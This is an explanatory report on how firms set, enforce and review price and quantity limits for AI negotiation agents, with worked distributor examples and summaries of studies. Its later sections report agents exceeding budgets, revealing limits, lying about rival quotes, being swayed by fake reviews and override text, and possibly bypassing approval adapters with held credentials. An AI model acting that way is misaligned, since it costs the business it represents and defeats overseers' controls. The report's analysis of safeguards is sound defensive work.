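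Revilla and Saenz are more convincing about employment, housing and healthcare, where automated decisions affect individuals. In their Walmart example, the company negotiates restocking terms with suppliers without human approval, and these two articles mostly don't cover dealings between companies. A company may still be sensible to have a person approve a first contract with a new supplier, but a European distributor that required approval for its usual carton orders would be doing so by choice.

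## Setting negotiation limits before the negotiation starts

A manager who approves limits instead of orders has to choose numbers before seeing the supplier's offer. The distributor's manager set the $21 price ceiling by adding a little to the current price of $20. Negotiation theory provides a better way to choose a ceiling and also explains why the agent needs more than one number.

### The reservation price and the best alternative

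A buyer's reservation price is the highest price at which a deal is at least as good as the buyer's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). If an equally good supplier sells the same cartons for $21, the buyer is better off paying its usual supplier $20.90 than switching, but better off switching than paying $21.10, so its reservation price is $21. If there is no such alternative, the $21 ceiling is based only on what someone felt comfortable paying.

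Alternatives are rarely identical. *Preparation, BATNAs & Power, Goal-Setting* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010) reprints an example by the legal scholar Russell Korobkin, in which a man wants to buy a catering business and could buy a different one for $190,000. If the business he prefers is worth $10,000 more to him, he should pay up to $200,000 for it. If he then finds a similar business for $175,000, his reservation price falls. Similarly, if the usual supplier's reliable deliveries were worth 50 cents a carton to the distributor, the distributor's reservation price would be $21.50.

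Sometimes no other supplier can deliver in time, and the distributor's alternative to a deal is having nothing to sell. In that case, it would still expect to make about $900 by buying 1,086 cartons at $29 each. An agent with a $21 ceiling would turn down an offer of $22 that week and give up an expected profit of about $8,500.

Decades before AI agents, Raiffa wrote in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* that negotiators usually work out their minimum acceptable deal very poorly. Automation may well make the problem worse, because a company that negotiates with 2,000 suppliers at once needs to know its best alternative to each of them and probably hasn't identified those alternatives.

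The supplier also has a reservation price. Suppose it is $18.50 because the supplier can sell the cartons elsewhere for that much. Any price between $18.50 and $21 then leaves both companies better off than walking away, and this range is the zone of possible agreement. On 1,086 cartons, the difference between the two limits is $2,715. If the supplier's minimum were $22, there would be no zone and the agent should walk away.

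### The target and the opening offer

The agent needs a target price and an opening offer as well as a ceiling at which to stop. Harvard's Program on Negotiation treats the target and the reservation point (the ceiling, for a buyer) as separate figures to work out before bargaining.

| Number | Example | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening offer | $18.00 | Names this price first |
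| Target | $19.25 | Tries to get this price |
| Reservation price | $21.00 | Walks away above this price |

Folberg and colleagues also reprint a warning from the negotiation writer Richard Shell that people who concentrate on their bottom line tend to end up just above it, while people with higher but realistic goals do better. However, high goals also make it more likely that the two sides fail to agree. This research is about people, and a language model may behave differently. Still, the instruction "pay no more than $21" gives an agent no reason to prefer $19 to $20.95.

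The opening offer may influence an agent even more than it influences a person. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that when language models negotiate over several terms, the first concrete values in the conversation strongly affect the result. If the supplier opens at $22, the distributor's agent may settle at a higher price than if the agent had opened at $18.

Companies usually want to hide their targets from suppliers. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that business heads and buyers at Maersk agree on a target price based on the market, their needs and their budget. The software doesn't show suppliers the target, but it rates each bid green, amber or red for competitiveness. A supplier could presumably estimate the target by lowering its bid in small steps until the color changed.

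Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, identify another setting that a manager might choose without much thought. They ran 9,840 negotiations in which two language models, a buyer and a seller, bargained over a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knew more about demand than the seller. In most of the experiments, the prompts included a discount factor, a number that sets how much value a deal loses with each extra round of bargaining. Differences in these factors accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design explained in how the two sides split the gains.

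Both models had both discount factors, whereas a real supplier wouldn't know how patient the distributor's agent was unless the agent revealed it. Liang and Xu point out that the patience a company prompts its agent to show need not match its real cost of delay, so a distributor in a hurry can still tell its agent to bargain patiently. A manager who adds "we need this by Friday" to the instructions could end up paying more per carton.

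### Trading one term against another

When two companies bargain only over price, one side's gain is the other's loss. Raiffa explains that with several terms they can often find a deal that is better for both. For example, suppose the distributor pays 30 days after delivery and borrows at 8% a year. Paying immediately would cost it

$20 × 0.08 × 30/365 = $0.13 a carton.

If the supplier is a small company that borrows at 15%, being paid 30 days earlier saves it about 25 cents a carton. Any discount between 13 and 25 cents for immediate payment would leave both companies better off. An agent given only the price ceiling can't tell whether a discount is worth accepting.

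On-time delivery is worth far more. If sales are spread evenly over seven days, a shipment that arrives a day late loses the distributor about 143 sales. Each of those cartons brings in $14 instead of $32, so the delay costs about $2,570, or $2.37 for each of the 1,086 cartons. A program can use these two figures to convert any offer into an effective price.

| Price | Delivery | Payment due | Effective price |
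|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | On time | 30 days | $20.00 |
| $19.50 | One day late | 30 days | $21.87 |
| $20.10 | On time | 60 days | $19.97 |

The cheapest offer on paper is the worst of the three, and the $21 ceiling would let the agent accept it.

Many contract terms are hard to convert into dollars. MIT Sloan Management Review gives the example of a buyer that offers suppliers 60 days' written notice of termination instead of keeping the right to end the contract at any time. That right is worth something to the buyer, but few managers could say how much it is worth per unit purchased.

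### Why people find trade-offs hard to state

Setting limits is difficult partly because a company doesn't have a single set of preferences. Raiffa recalls that Ellsworth Bunker, who negotiated the Panama Canal Treaty for the United States, spent much less time bargaining with Panama than with departments of his own government. At the distributor, the sales manager wants early delivery, the finance manager wants late payment and the warehouse manager wants small shipments. Choosing a figure such as $2.37 for a day's delay settles a disagreement between them, possibly before they realize they disagree.

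Even one person's answers can be unreliable. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues reviewed what was holding automated negotiators back in *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017). They note that people often struggle to express their preferences and that their answers change depending on whether an outcome looks like a gain or a loss. The distributor's manager might approve $20.50 when it is described as "50 cents under the ceiling" but reject it as "50 cents more than last week". People also care whether the other side listened to them and whether the deal is good for the relationship, and a price ceiling captures neither.

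*AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how well AI agents work with users, separates four ways in which stated preferences fall short, using the example of someone who asks an agent to book a flight to New York:

- The user forgets to mention the dates.
- The user would accept a layover but not a higher price.
- The user's budget is too low for any available flight.
- The user realises they need checked luggage only when the agent shows them a fare that includes it.

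A longer questionnaire would mainly help the distributor's manager remember forgotten preferences. But the manager can't say in advance what a combined delivery of two products would be worth if nobody has thought that the supplier might offer one.

People usually find it easier to choose between two complete offers than to put a price on each term. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, quotes Jacob Gorm Larsen, then head of digital procurement at Maersk, who thought that making people choose between alternatives showed software much more clearly which trade-offs they care about. For instance, a manager who prefers $20 a carton with payment after 30 days to $20.10 with payment after 60 days values the extra 30 days at less than 10 cents a carton. A finance manager who values them at 13 cents can then object before the agent starts using the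 lower value.

The agent can also ask the manager during the negotiation. Baarslag and colleagues recommend asking only when the expected benefit outweighs the burden on the person. Suppose the supplier offers a discount of 5 cents a carton, or about $54 in total, for a term the manager never mentioned. If there is a 10% chance that the manager's answer would change the agent's decision, asking is worth at most $5.40, which is less than the $10 of the manager's time it would take. A discount of 30 cents a carton would be worth asking about.

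### Walmart's pilot in Canada

In one example of such a process, Walmart's first trial of Pactum's chatbot involved 89 suppliers, five buyers, Pactum, and staff from Walmart Canada's finance, treasury and legal departments. The three-month pilot covered things that Walmart Canada uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. Harvard Business Review described the trial in 2022, and ProcureCon Supply Chain's *Here's How Walmart Used an AI Chatbot to Automate Supplier Negotiations* summarises the results.

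ProcureCon Supply Chain doesn't explain who chose which number. In the companies that MIT Sloan Management Review studied, business heads and buyers set the acceptable trade-offs. Kahn reports that Pactum's negotiation experts help clients answer the questions used to set their targets and limits. Involving the treasury was sensible because buyers often don't know what a day of credit is worth.

| | Pilot | Later reports |
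|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that reached an agreement | 64%, against a target of 20% | 68% (2022) |
| Average savings | 1.5% | 7% to 10% (2023) |
| Kind of supplier | Small suppliers in Canada | Small and mid-sized suppliers in several countries |

The average negotiation in the pilot took 11 days. ProcureCon Supply Chain mentions 89 suppliers in one place and 100 invited suppliers in another, so the 64% agreement rate could mean either 57 or 64 agreements. Perhaps Walmart invited 100 suppliers and 89 took part. Either total is far above the target.

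The payment terms affect the result more. ProcureCon Supply Chain reports an average "35-day extension". If Walmart paid 35 days later and its cost of capital was 8% a year, the delay was worth almost 0.8% of the spending, about half as much as the price savings. If the pilot extended the average payment term *to* 35 days, the benefit was probably much smaller.

Neither ProcureCon Supply Chain nor MIT Sloan Management Review describes a control group, such as similar suppliers that Walmart's buyers approached themselves. Many small suppliers had never had a chance to negotiate with Walmart, so an email offering faster payment for a discount might have achieved some of the same savings. The 1.5% saving also seems to apply only to suppliers that agreed. If all suppliers had equal sales, the saving across all the suppliers Walmart approached would be closer to 1%.

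Walmart had moved on to other suppliers, countries and products by the time of the later figure of 7% to 10%, so the increase doesn't show that the chatbot became five times better. Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand gave Kahn another range, a gain in profitability of 2.8% to 6.8% on each deal for a large customer like Walmart. Pactum then charged some customers a share of their first-year gains and others a fee for each successful negotiation, so it had a financial interest in generous estimates.

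Suppliers seem to have accepted the system. In follow-up surveys, 67% found it easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. The results are encouraging for routine purchases with simple terms, but they are much weaker evidence for the distributor's case, because a company buying shopping carts knows roughly how many it needs and doesn't have to guess next week's demand.

### How a fixed limit goes out of date

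Baarslag and colleagues warn that an agent working from old preferences will keep pursuing goals its user no longer has. A similar problem arises when the preferences stay the same but the market moves. Suppose the distributor's $21 ceiling was right when the manager approved it, because an equally good rival charged $21. If the rival changes its price before the distributor orders its 1,086 cartons, the ceiling is no longer right.

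| Rival's new price | What the agent does under the $21 ceiling | Cost to the distributor |
|---|---|---|
| $19 | May accept any price up to $21 from the usual supplier | Up to $2 × 1,086 = $2,172 |
| $23 | Rejects the usual supplier's offer of $22, so the distributor pays the rival $23 | $1 × 1,086 = $1,086 |

The overpayment is larger and harder to notice. If the agent rejects $22, the records show a failed negotiation, and somebody has to find the cartons elsewhere. But an agent that pays $20.50 while a rival supplier charges $19 leaves a record of a successful deal below the ceiling.

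A change in price should also change the quantity. At $23 a carton, the distributor gains $9 on each extra carton it sells and loses $9 on each one left over, so its best order is 1,000 cartons instead of 1,086. An agent that negotiates the price but treats the quantity as fixed would still order 1,086, even with a perfect price limit.

### How a false forecast passes every limit

The mistaken order for 1,686 cartons passes both limits at the volume price of $19.50, because the total is only $32,877.

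Only $543 of the $843 saving the agent reports is on cartons the distributor needed. The other $300 is a discount on the 600 surplus cartons. Even with the discount, the distributor loses $5.50 on each surplus carton it clears at $14, for a total loss of $3,300.

Liang and Xu recommend a profit check for weaker models. In their experiments, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. They deliberately left out the approval rules and cost databases that companies normally add, so the 19.2% isn't an estimate of how often real deployments fail. A profit check would catch contracts that lose money on the agent's own figures. But the distributor's program would calculate profit from the false forecast, which gives the 1,686 cartons an expected profit of about $18,700, so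 the purchase would pass the check.

More sophisticated risk measures have the same weakness. For high-stakes negotiations, Baarslag and colleagues suggest conditional value at risk, the average result in the worst few percent of cases. With the correct forecast and order, the distributor would make about $4,060 on average in the worst 5% of weeks. With the false forecast and the larger order, the same calculation gives about $12,100, roughly three times as much, so the mistaken order looks safer.

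### What the remedies cost

Several changes to the limits would help, assuming that the agent obeys them. None of them deals with both price changes and false forecasts.

| Remedy | Rival drops to $19 | Rival rises to $23 | False forecast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling tied to a price index | Lowers the ceiling | Raises the ceiling | No help | The index may not match the supplier's market |
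| Expiry date | Shortens the problem | Shortens the problem | No help | Orders may stop if nobody renews the limit |
| Lower ceiling for larger orders | No help | No help | Catches it, with a separate forecast | Flags real growth |
| Tighter quantity limit when demand is uncertain | No help | No help | Catches it only if the program measures past errors | More reviews in busy weeks |
| Ranges over several terms | No help | No help | No help | More estimates to keep correct |
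| Escalation near the ceiling | No help | A buyer sees the $22 offer | No help | A buyer's time and a waiting supplier |

#### Price indexes and expiry dates

The simplest index-linked ceiling is

ceiling = $21 × index today / index on the day of approval.

If the index falls from 100 to 95, the ceiling becomes $19.95. But if the index tracks a raw material that makes up only half of the supplier's costs, the right ceiling is about $20.48, and an agent limited to $19.95 would reject fair offers. The program also needs a rule for missing or absurd index values. At Citigroup, the trading system replaced a missing price with −1, which hid the size of the trader's mistake.

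A buyer can measure its best alternative directly by getting fresh quotes from rival suppliers. Walker's Shortbread, a Scottish baker described in the MIT Sloan Management Review article, asks suppliers for quotes before it holds an auction, partly to learn the current market price. This is probably the best way to fix the distributor's price ceiling, though rival suppliers may stop replying if they never win an order.

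An expiry date limits how long a bad ceiling can last. If the rival dropped its price to $19 just after the manager approved the limits for a 13-week quarter, the distributor could overpay by up to $28,236 before the next review. With a four-week limit, the maximum would be $8,688. But orders mustn't stop when a limit expires, because a week without stock costs the distributor about $10,700 in profit on average. A buyer should instead approve each order until the manager renews the limit.

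#### Limits that depend on quantity and uncertainty

The distributor could deal with the false forecast by lowering the price ceiling as the order grows. The next table shows the highest price at which a larger order is as profitable, on average, as 1,086 cartons at $20. It uses the normal forecast, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200.

| Order | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|
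| 1,200 cartons | $19.84 |
| 1,400 cartons | $19.20 |
| 1,686 cartons | $18.33 |

The supplier's offer of $19.50 for 1,686 cartons fails this test by more than a dollar. But the program has to calculate the table from something other than the new forecast, such as the median of the last eight weeks' sales. If it used the false forecast, the offer would pass easily.

The test would also reject the order during a real promotion, so an order that fails should go to a planner, who can check whether there is a promotion.

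Uncertain demand makes large orders more attractive, because running out costs the distributor more than having cartons left over. With a standard deviation of 500, an order of 1,400 cartons is worth considering at $19.85 instead of $19.20. But the result could also be much worse, so there is a good case for a tighter limit on order size in such weeks. The manager might let the agent order up to 30% above the eight-week median when forecasts have been accurate, and only 10% above it when they haven't.

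The program would need to estimate accuracy from past errors, because the false forecast still has a standard deviation of 200 even though the previous week's forecast was wrong by 600. But this rule would send the most orders to planners in unpredictable weeks, when they are probably busiest.

#### Ranges over several terms

If the agent may bargain over delivery and payment as well as price, the manager can approve a range for each. Suppose the agent may pay up to $21 a carton, accept delivery up to a day late, and pay at any time from delivery to 60 days later. It could then agree to pay $21 on delivery for cartons that arrive a day late. Each term would be within its range, but the effective price would be $23.50 a carton.

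A ceiling on the effective price prevents this, but it relies on more estimates, and each of them can go out of date. If the distributor's borrowing rate rose from 8% to 12%, 30 days of credit would be worth 20 cents a carton instead of 13. The separate ranges are still useful because costs don't always rise steadily. For example, a second day's delay might lose the distributor a regular customer.

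#### Escalation near the boundary

Instead of walking away at $21.01, the agent could send any offer between $20.50 and $22.50 to a buyer. In the week when the rival charges $23, the buyer would see the supplier's $22 offer, check the rival's price and save $1,086 with perhaps ten minutes' work. This doesn't help when the market price falls, because a $20 deal is below the range that goes to the buyer. Pactum advertises that anything outside a customer's limits goes to the customer's team, and that limits can differ by region, product category or business unit.

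Needing approval can help in bargaining. Raiffa describes a company president who accepts a deal but adds that the board will have to ratify it. This may win a last concession or may annoy the other side.

Over many weeks, a supplier could learn where the boundary is. If offers below $20.50 get an immediate yes and higher ones take a day, the supplier will soon offer $20.49. Baarslag and colleagues argue that a negotiator should be predictable to its user but not to its opponent. The distributor could send a few ordinary offers to a buyer at random, so that the supplier can't tell from a delay that its price was over the boundary.

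## Making the agent keep to its limits

Even if a manager chooses every limit well, the agent may still pay $22 a carton. Limits that exist only in the agent's instructions work only if the language model follows them, and researchers have measured how often models fail to.

### How often negotiating agents break a budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had pairs of AI agents bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The buyer's instructions included "Only accept the deal if it's within budget; otherwise, reject the offer." The researchers ran each negotiation at five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's estimated cost, and ended it after 30 rounds if the agents had not agreed.

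| Buyer's model | Rate of deals over budget |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% |
| o3 | 2.73% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% |

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't show how a company's current agent would behave. GPT-4o also judged from each conversation whether the two sides had a deal, and it may have misjudged some of them. The pattern is more useful than the exact figures. The best bargainer overall, o3, broke its budget far more often than GPT-4o mini did, so a company can't assume an agent that gets good prices also stays within its limits.

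Models went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price, so the breach rates at those budgets must be higher than the averages in the table. In a normal week, the supplier's $20 price is below the distributor's $21 ceiling, and a test on normal weeks would probably find no breaches. The ceiling matters when the supplier asks $22, so the distributor should test its agent on weeks like that.

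A breach can also be large. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900.

Newer models do better, at least in *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, on cases from a business-school negotiation course. It measured how often each model avoided deals worse than its BATNA. Nine models did so at least 99% of the time, and the lowest score was 95.0%. GPT-4.1 scored 97.8%, so it failed about as often as it had gone over budget in the earlier test, although the two measures aren't identical.

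These scores somewhat overstate how well models keep to their limits, because the study began with 326 candidate models and kept only those that reliably walked away when no acceptable deal existed. A company that picks a model for its price or speed hasn't applied that filter. If the distributor places 300 orders in a week when suppliers are asking more than the ceilings allow, even a 1% failure rate means three orders over the limit.

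*PieArena* also found two failures that could break a limit even when the agent tries to follow it. GPT-5.2's calculations were always correct, but GPT-4.1's were correct only 5.4% of the time, and an agent can't keep an effective price below $21 if it can't calculate that price. Claude Opus 4.5 produced its final terms in the required format only 68.3% of the time, and it often failed because it added an explanation to otherwise correct terms. A program that receives an order in the wrong format should ask the agent to resend it rather than guess which number is the price, and should pass the order to a buyer after a second failure.

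### Whether agents keep their limits private

In their budget experiment, Zhu and colleagues also instructed buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary. Many revealed it early, when the seller asked. Sellers then moved their offers towards that number, and some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way.

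Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts. The gap between the best and worst average discount was almost nine percentage points. Part of this gap is automatic, because a buyer with a low budget can only close a deal at a low price. But the researchers also saw buyers accept an offer as soon as it was below the budget, even though they were instructed to get the lowest price possible.

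Real money doesn't necessarily make agents more discreet. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each gave a Claude agent $100 to spend on colleagues' belongings, and the agents closed 186 deals without asking anyone for approval. One agent shopping for a bicycle told the whole market that it had up to $100 to spend. It paid $65 for a folding bike that needed repairs, less than the seller's $75 asking price, so the announcement may have done no harm here. But a supplier who negotiates with the distributor every week would remember the limit.

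A hostile counterpart can manipulate an agent into revealing its bargaining position. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and each agent bargained with every other over purchases, leases and job offers. This early version covers about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan puts the total in the published version at more than 180,000. The agent that claimed the most value used this tactic, but its opponents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with, so it did not win the overall prize.

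The competition's overall winner prepared carefully before each negotiation, and its instructions included safeguards to hide that preparation from the other side. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, so the differences came from the instructions, and better instructions may well help the distributor keep its limits private. But GPT-4o mini is an old model, and the competition scored agents on value, speed and the impression they made, not on whether they kept to a limit.

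A simpler precaution is to leave the ceiling out of the agent's instructions so that the agent can't reveal it. The distributor could give the agent the $18 opening offer and the $19.25 target, and keep the $21 ceiling in the program that checks each order. The agent would then learn that a price was too high only when the program rejected it, so some bargaining would be wasted. A supplier could also still estimate the ceiling from repeated rejections.

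### Bad deals inside the limits

An agent can obey every limit and still buy badly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and contractors represented by other agents. Between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, the customers' agents chose the first proposal they received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions.

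The result doesn't show how much money the habit cost, because the first proposal may have been as good as the others. But the habit could be expensive for the distributor, whose agent might accept the first offer below $21 and pay $20.90 while a $19.50 offer from another supplier is on its way. Ordinary code can prevent this by blocking any order until the agent has three quotes on file or the deadline for quotes has passed.

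Bansal and colleagues also let businesses advertise with invented credentials, fake reviews or text meant to override the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it, while GPT-4o and two small open models sent much more money to the manipulative businesses. The distributor should therefore take a supplier's qualifications from its own records, not from anything the supplier sends.

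An agent can also stay within its price limit and still negotiate badly. Anthropic ran extra versions of its market in which a smaller model represented some employees. For the same item, a buyer with Claude Opus 4.5 paid $2.45 less than one with Claude Haiku 4.5, in a market where the median price was $12. Employees with the weaker model didn't notice the disadvantage. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Like the distributor's 600 surplus cartons, the snowboard was within budget but unneeded.

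A limit on price also doesn't stop an agent from lying about its alternatives. *PieArena* measured lie rates of about 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, and found that models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share of the gains. If the distributor's agent invents a rival quote of $19, the order will pass every numerical check. Somebody would have to read a sample of the messages to find such lies.

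### A hard block between the agent and the supplier

A limit in the prompt is one of many sentences the model processes, including everything the supplier writes. The model may fail to apply it, miscalculate, or give more weight to a supplier's claim that prices have risen everywhere. An agent that stayed within the limit in 1,000 tests might exceed it after a model update.

A hard block is ordinary code that runs after the agent has decided to buy and before the order leaves the company. It stops the order if the price is above the limit. The supplier's wording can't change the result, because the code uses only numbers. Citigroup's trader could override the warnings but not the hard blocks.

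The code has to read the order itself, not the agent's description of it, and compare prices in the same units. If the limit is $21 a carton, a carton holds 12 items, and the supplier quotes $1.80 an item, the carton costs $21.60 and is over the limit. A program that compares 1.80 with 21 will let the order through. The code should also stop any order with a missing price.

The agent must also have no other way to buy, such as accepting an offer by email. It should not be able to edit the file that contains the limits either, which a developer can easily overlook after giving it access to the whole purchasing folder.

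Blocking everything above the ordinary limits would be costly, since a price above the limit, such as $22, is still good when the rival charges $23. The distributor can instead set two thresholds for most checks. An order beyond the lower threshold needs approval from a buyer or planner, and nobody can approve an order beyond the higher one in the ordering system.

| Check | Goes to a person | Hard block |
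|---|---|---|
| Price | Above $21 a carton | Above $32, the selling price |
| Quantity | Above 1,300 cartons, which is 30% over the eight-week median | Above 2,500 cartons |
| Supplier | On the approved list, but with new bank details | Not on the approved list |
| Contract length | More than one delivery | Automatic renewal |
| Cumulative spending | Above $30,000 for one delivery week | Above $50,000 for one delivery week |
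| Expiry | The limits have expired | The forecast has expired |

The numbers are illustrative. The quantity check catches the order for 1,686 cartons. Contract length is easy to forget because a long contract can look like a small order. If the agent agrees to buy 1,086 cartons a week for a year, the first delivery costs $21,720 and passes the spending check, but the distributor has committed to spending $1,129,440.

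The expiry check matters because some agents keep bargaining when they should stop. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, weaker buyers sometimes kept pushing for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the 30 rounds ran out. An agent that bargains past Friday at 17:00 would be buying for a forecast that no longer holds.

#### Why a limit on each order isn't enough

Suppose a low-stock alert fires every hour until somebody turns it off, and the procurement agent starts five times. Each time, it orders 1,686 cartons for $33,720. Each order is below the original $50,000 per-order limit, but together they cost $168,600.

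The distributor now has 8,430 cartons. If customers want 1,000 and it sells off the rest at $14 each, it loses $32,580 that week instead of earning $11,484. It might get less than $14 each for so many.

A cap on cumulative spending stops this. With a hard cap of $50,000 for each delivery week, the program rejects the second order because the total would be $67,440. The lower threshold of $30,000 is still necessary because two normal orders total $43,440, which is under the hard cap.

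If the program resets the weekly total at midnight on Sunday, the agent can spend the full limit late on Sunday and again on Monday. A rolling seven-day total prevents this, but it would count two normal orders together if one Monday's order went out ten minutes earlier than the previous Monday's. Assigning each order to the week of its delivery solves both problems.

The program also has to count an order when the agent places it, because the invoice may arrive weeks later. If five orders arrive in the same second, the program could check each one against a total of zero and approve them all. To prevent this, it must check the total and reserve the money in a single step, then release the reservation only after confirming that the supplier has rejected or cancelled the order.

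Caps on individual products miss an error that raises every order a little. Suppose a fault in the sales database raises all 300 forecasts by 20%. Each order grows from 1,086 cartons to 1,286 and costs $25,720, which is still within the caps of 1,300 cartons and $30,000. The company spends an extra $1.2 million in one week. A cap on total spending, set 10% above the normal $6.5 million, would catch the error. The orders still waiting when that cap is reached are no worse than those that got through, so the program should pause them all and alert a manager.

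### Tying an approval to the order

When a check sends an order to a planner, the planner's approval should authorise only that order, but in many systems it doesn't. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't show what she approved or which rules applied. The agent may also hold the password it needs to act, in which case it can go ahead without her approval.

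One design turns the approval into a record that a program checks immediately before an irreversible action. The program stores each record in a ledger, a file where it can add entries but can't change old ones.

| Part of the record | In the distributor's case | What the program checks before ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Copies of the forecast, recent sales and the supplier's offer, as the planner saw them | The ledger contains the copies |
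| Exact order | 1,086 cartons at $20 from the usual supplier | The order about to go out is identical |
| Policy version | Version 7 of the limits | The purchase began under the same version |
| Path taken | Forecast, quantity, bargaining, planner's approval | The path includes an approval of the right kind |

The program compares two orders by their hashes, short codes that change if anything in the order changes. The workflow software supplies the path, never the model, so an agent can't get an order through by claiming that a planner has seen it.

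A separate component, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call the adapter, holds the credential for the supplier's ordering system. The agent can only send order requests to the adapter, which rejects them if any check fails. The researchers note that coding agents such as Claude Code usually run commands where they can access the user's credentials, so an agent could bypass the adapter. To prevent this, the distributor would have to keep the ordering credential off the agent's computer or block that computer's connection to the supplier's system.

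The distributor could also send the agent's emails through the adapter. The design assumes that the adapter, the ledger and the programs that validate the workflow are trustworthy, so anyone who controls one of them can defeat it.

#### One purchase from start to finish

On Monday the forecasting agent misreads the bulk sale, and the calculated order is 1,686 cartons. A program opens the purchase and locks it to version 7 of the limits. The procurement agent negotiates a price of $19.50. The quantity is above 1,300 cartons, so the order goes to a planner.

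The planner sees that one customer bought the 600 extra cartons, and changes the order to 1,086 at the supplier's usual price of $20. The ledger stores separate hashes of the original order, the change and the result. The adapter will now place only the corrected order.

The design requires approval of the exact order, so this approval comes after the bargaining, although a correction is easiest earlier, at the handoff. To catch errors at that point too, the distributor could have the planner approve the quantity at the handoff. A rule in code could then approve the final order if the quantity matched and the price was no more than $21. The design allows such rules if each use adds its own record to the ledger.

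After the order is approved, the supplier asks whether the distributor would take 1,100 cartons, because that fills a pallet. The agent agrees and changes the order. The hash no longer matches, so the adapter refuses the order. This is strict, given that the 14 extra cartons can lose the distributor at most $84. If this happens often, the manager could write a rule that approves increases of up to 2%.

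**A changed forecast.** On Tuesday a new forecast puts mean demand at 800 cartons, which makes the best order 886. The approved order for 1,086 still matches its record, so the adapter would place it. *Guarded Commits* has no rule for evidence that changes after the approval. The distributor should add one, such as sending the order back to the planner whenever a new forecast changes the recommended quantity by more than 5%.

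Changing the limits while a purchase is open raises a similar problem. If the manager lowers the price ceiling to $19 on Tuesday, the adapter still checks this purchase against version 7, which has a ceiling of $21. That makes sense for an audit, which should judge a decision by the rules in force at the time. But a manager who lowers a ceiling usually wants the change to apply at once, so the program should cancel open purchases and restart them under the new version.

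If the planner is ill and never opens the approval request, the adapter orders nothing. The paper doesn't specify a timeout or what to do when it expires. The distributor could set a rule to order its standing fallback of 1,000 cartons an hour before the supplier's deadline if the request is still unanswered. The rule must also close the purchase to further orders, or a planner who approves the original request that evening would cause a second order.

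If the connection fails after the adapter sends the order for 1,086 cartons but before the supplier replies, the adapter sends the order again with the same key, a code it derives from the approval record. The key lets the supplier's system ignore a duplicate.

This works only if the supplier's system recognises such keys. A small supplier that takes orders by email won't recognise them, so somebody would have to phone the supplier before the adapter tried again. Each of the five low-stock alerts also starts a new purchase with its own record and key, so the key doesn't stop those purchases and only the cumulative cap does.

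#### How far the evidence goes

Nobody reports using the design to buy anything in *Guarded Commits*. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 records of past decisions from other kinds of work:

- 33,056 reviews of code written by agents
- 236,532 machine translations that people checked before publication
- 1,447 records from a writing assistant

The software could exactly reconstruct the item under review wherever the record included it. This shows that a company could store enough to reconstruct what it approved, but not that the adapter would withstand an agent looking for a way around it. The path checker made no mistakes on 999 workflow plans, but the researchers had invented the plans and planted the faults themselves.

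The replay does show a risk in replacing a reviewer with a rule, such as the one for increases of up to 2%. The researchers tried a rule that skipped the review of short, apparently low-risk translations. In about 63% of the extra cases it skipped, the human reviewer had originally decided differently, often by editing the text. Some of those edits only made a sentence smoother, so 63% is not an error rate. Still, the distributor should compare any such rule with its planners' past decisions before relying on it.

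Reusing old approvals would spare the distributor few reviews. The design permits reuse only when the evidence is effectively identical, and reuse under that rule would have avoided 0.9% of the code reviews. Sales figures change every week, so the evidence for two purchases will rarely match. The researchers also acknowledge that the design adds little where a company's existing system already performs equivalent checks, and some purchasing departments' systems may already perform most of them.

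The design guarantees only that the order matches a valid approval. If the planner had approved 1,686 cartons on Monday, the record would have been complete and the adapter would have ordered exactly 1,686.

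## Keeping limits and forecasts under review

A program can confirm that an order complied with the limits in force, but those limits may have been out of date for months. The available evidence suggests that people seldom revisit such settings. When they do intervene, their changes help in some situations and lose money in others.

This evidence comes from coding agents, a simulated personal assistant, and people who plan supplies or set prices with ordinary software. None of it tracks a procurement agent's limits over time.

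### Permissions that keep growing

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets the agent run some kind of shell command without asking. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to delete a file or start a program.

Many of these rules are broader than they look. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% have one allowing an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives and so can do almost anything. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. If they cover all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they cover only users with rules, about a quarter of all active users wrote a very broad one.

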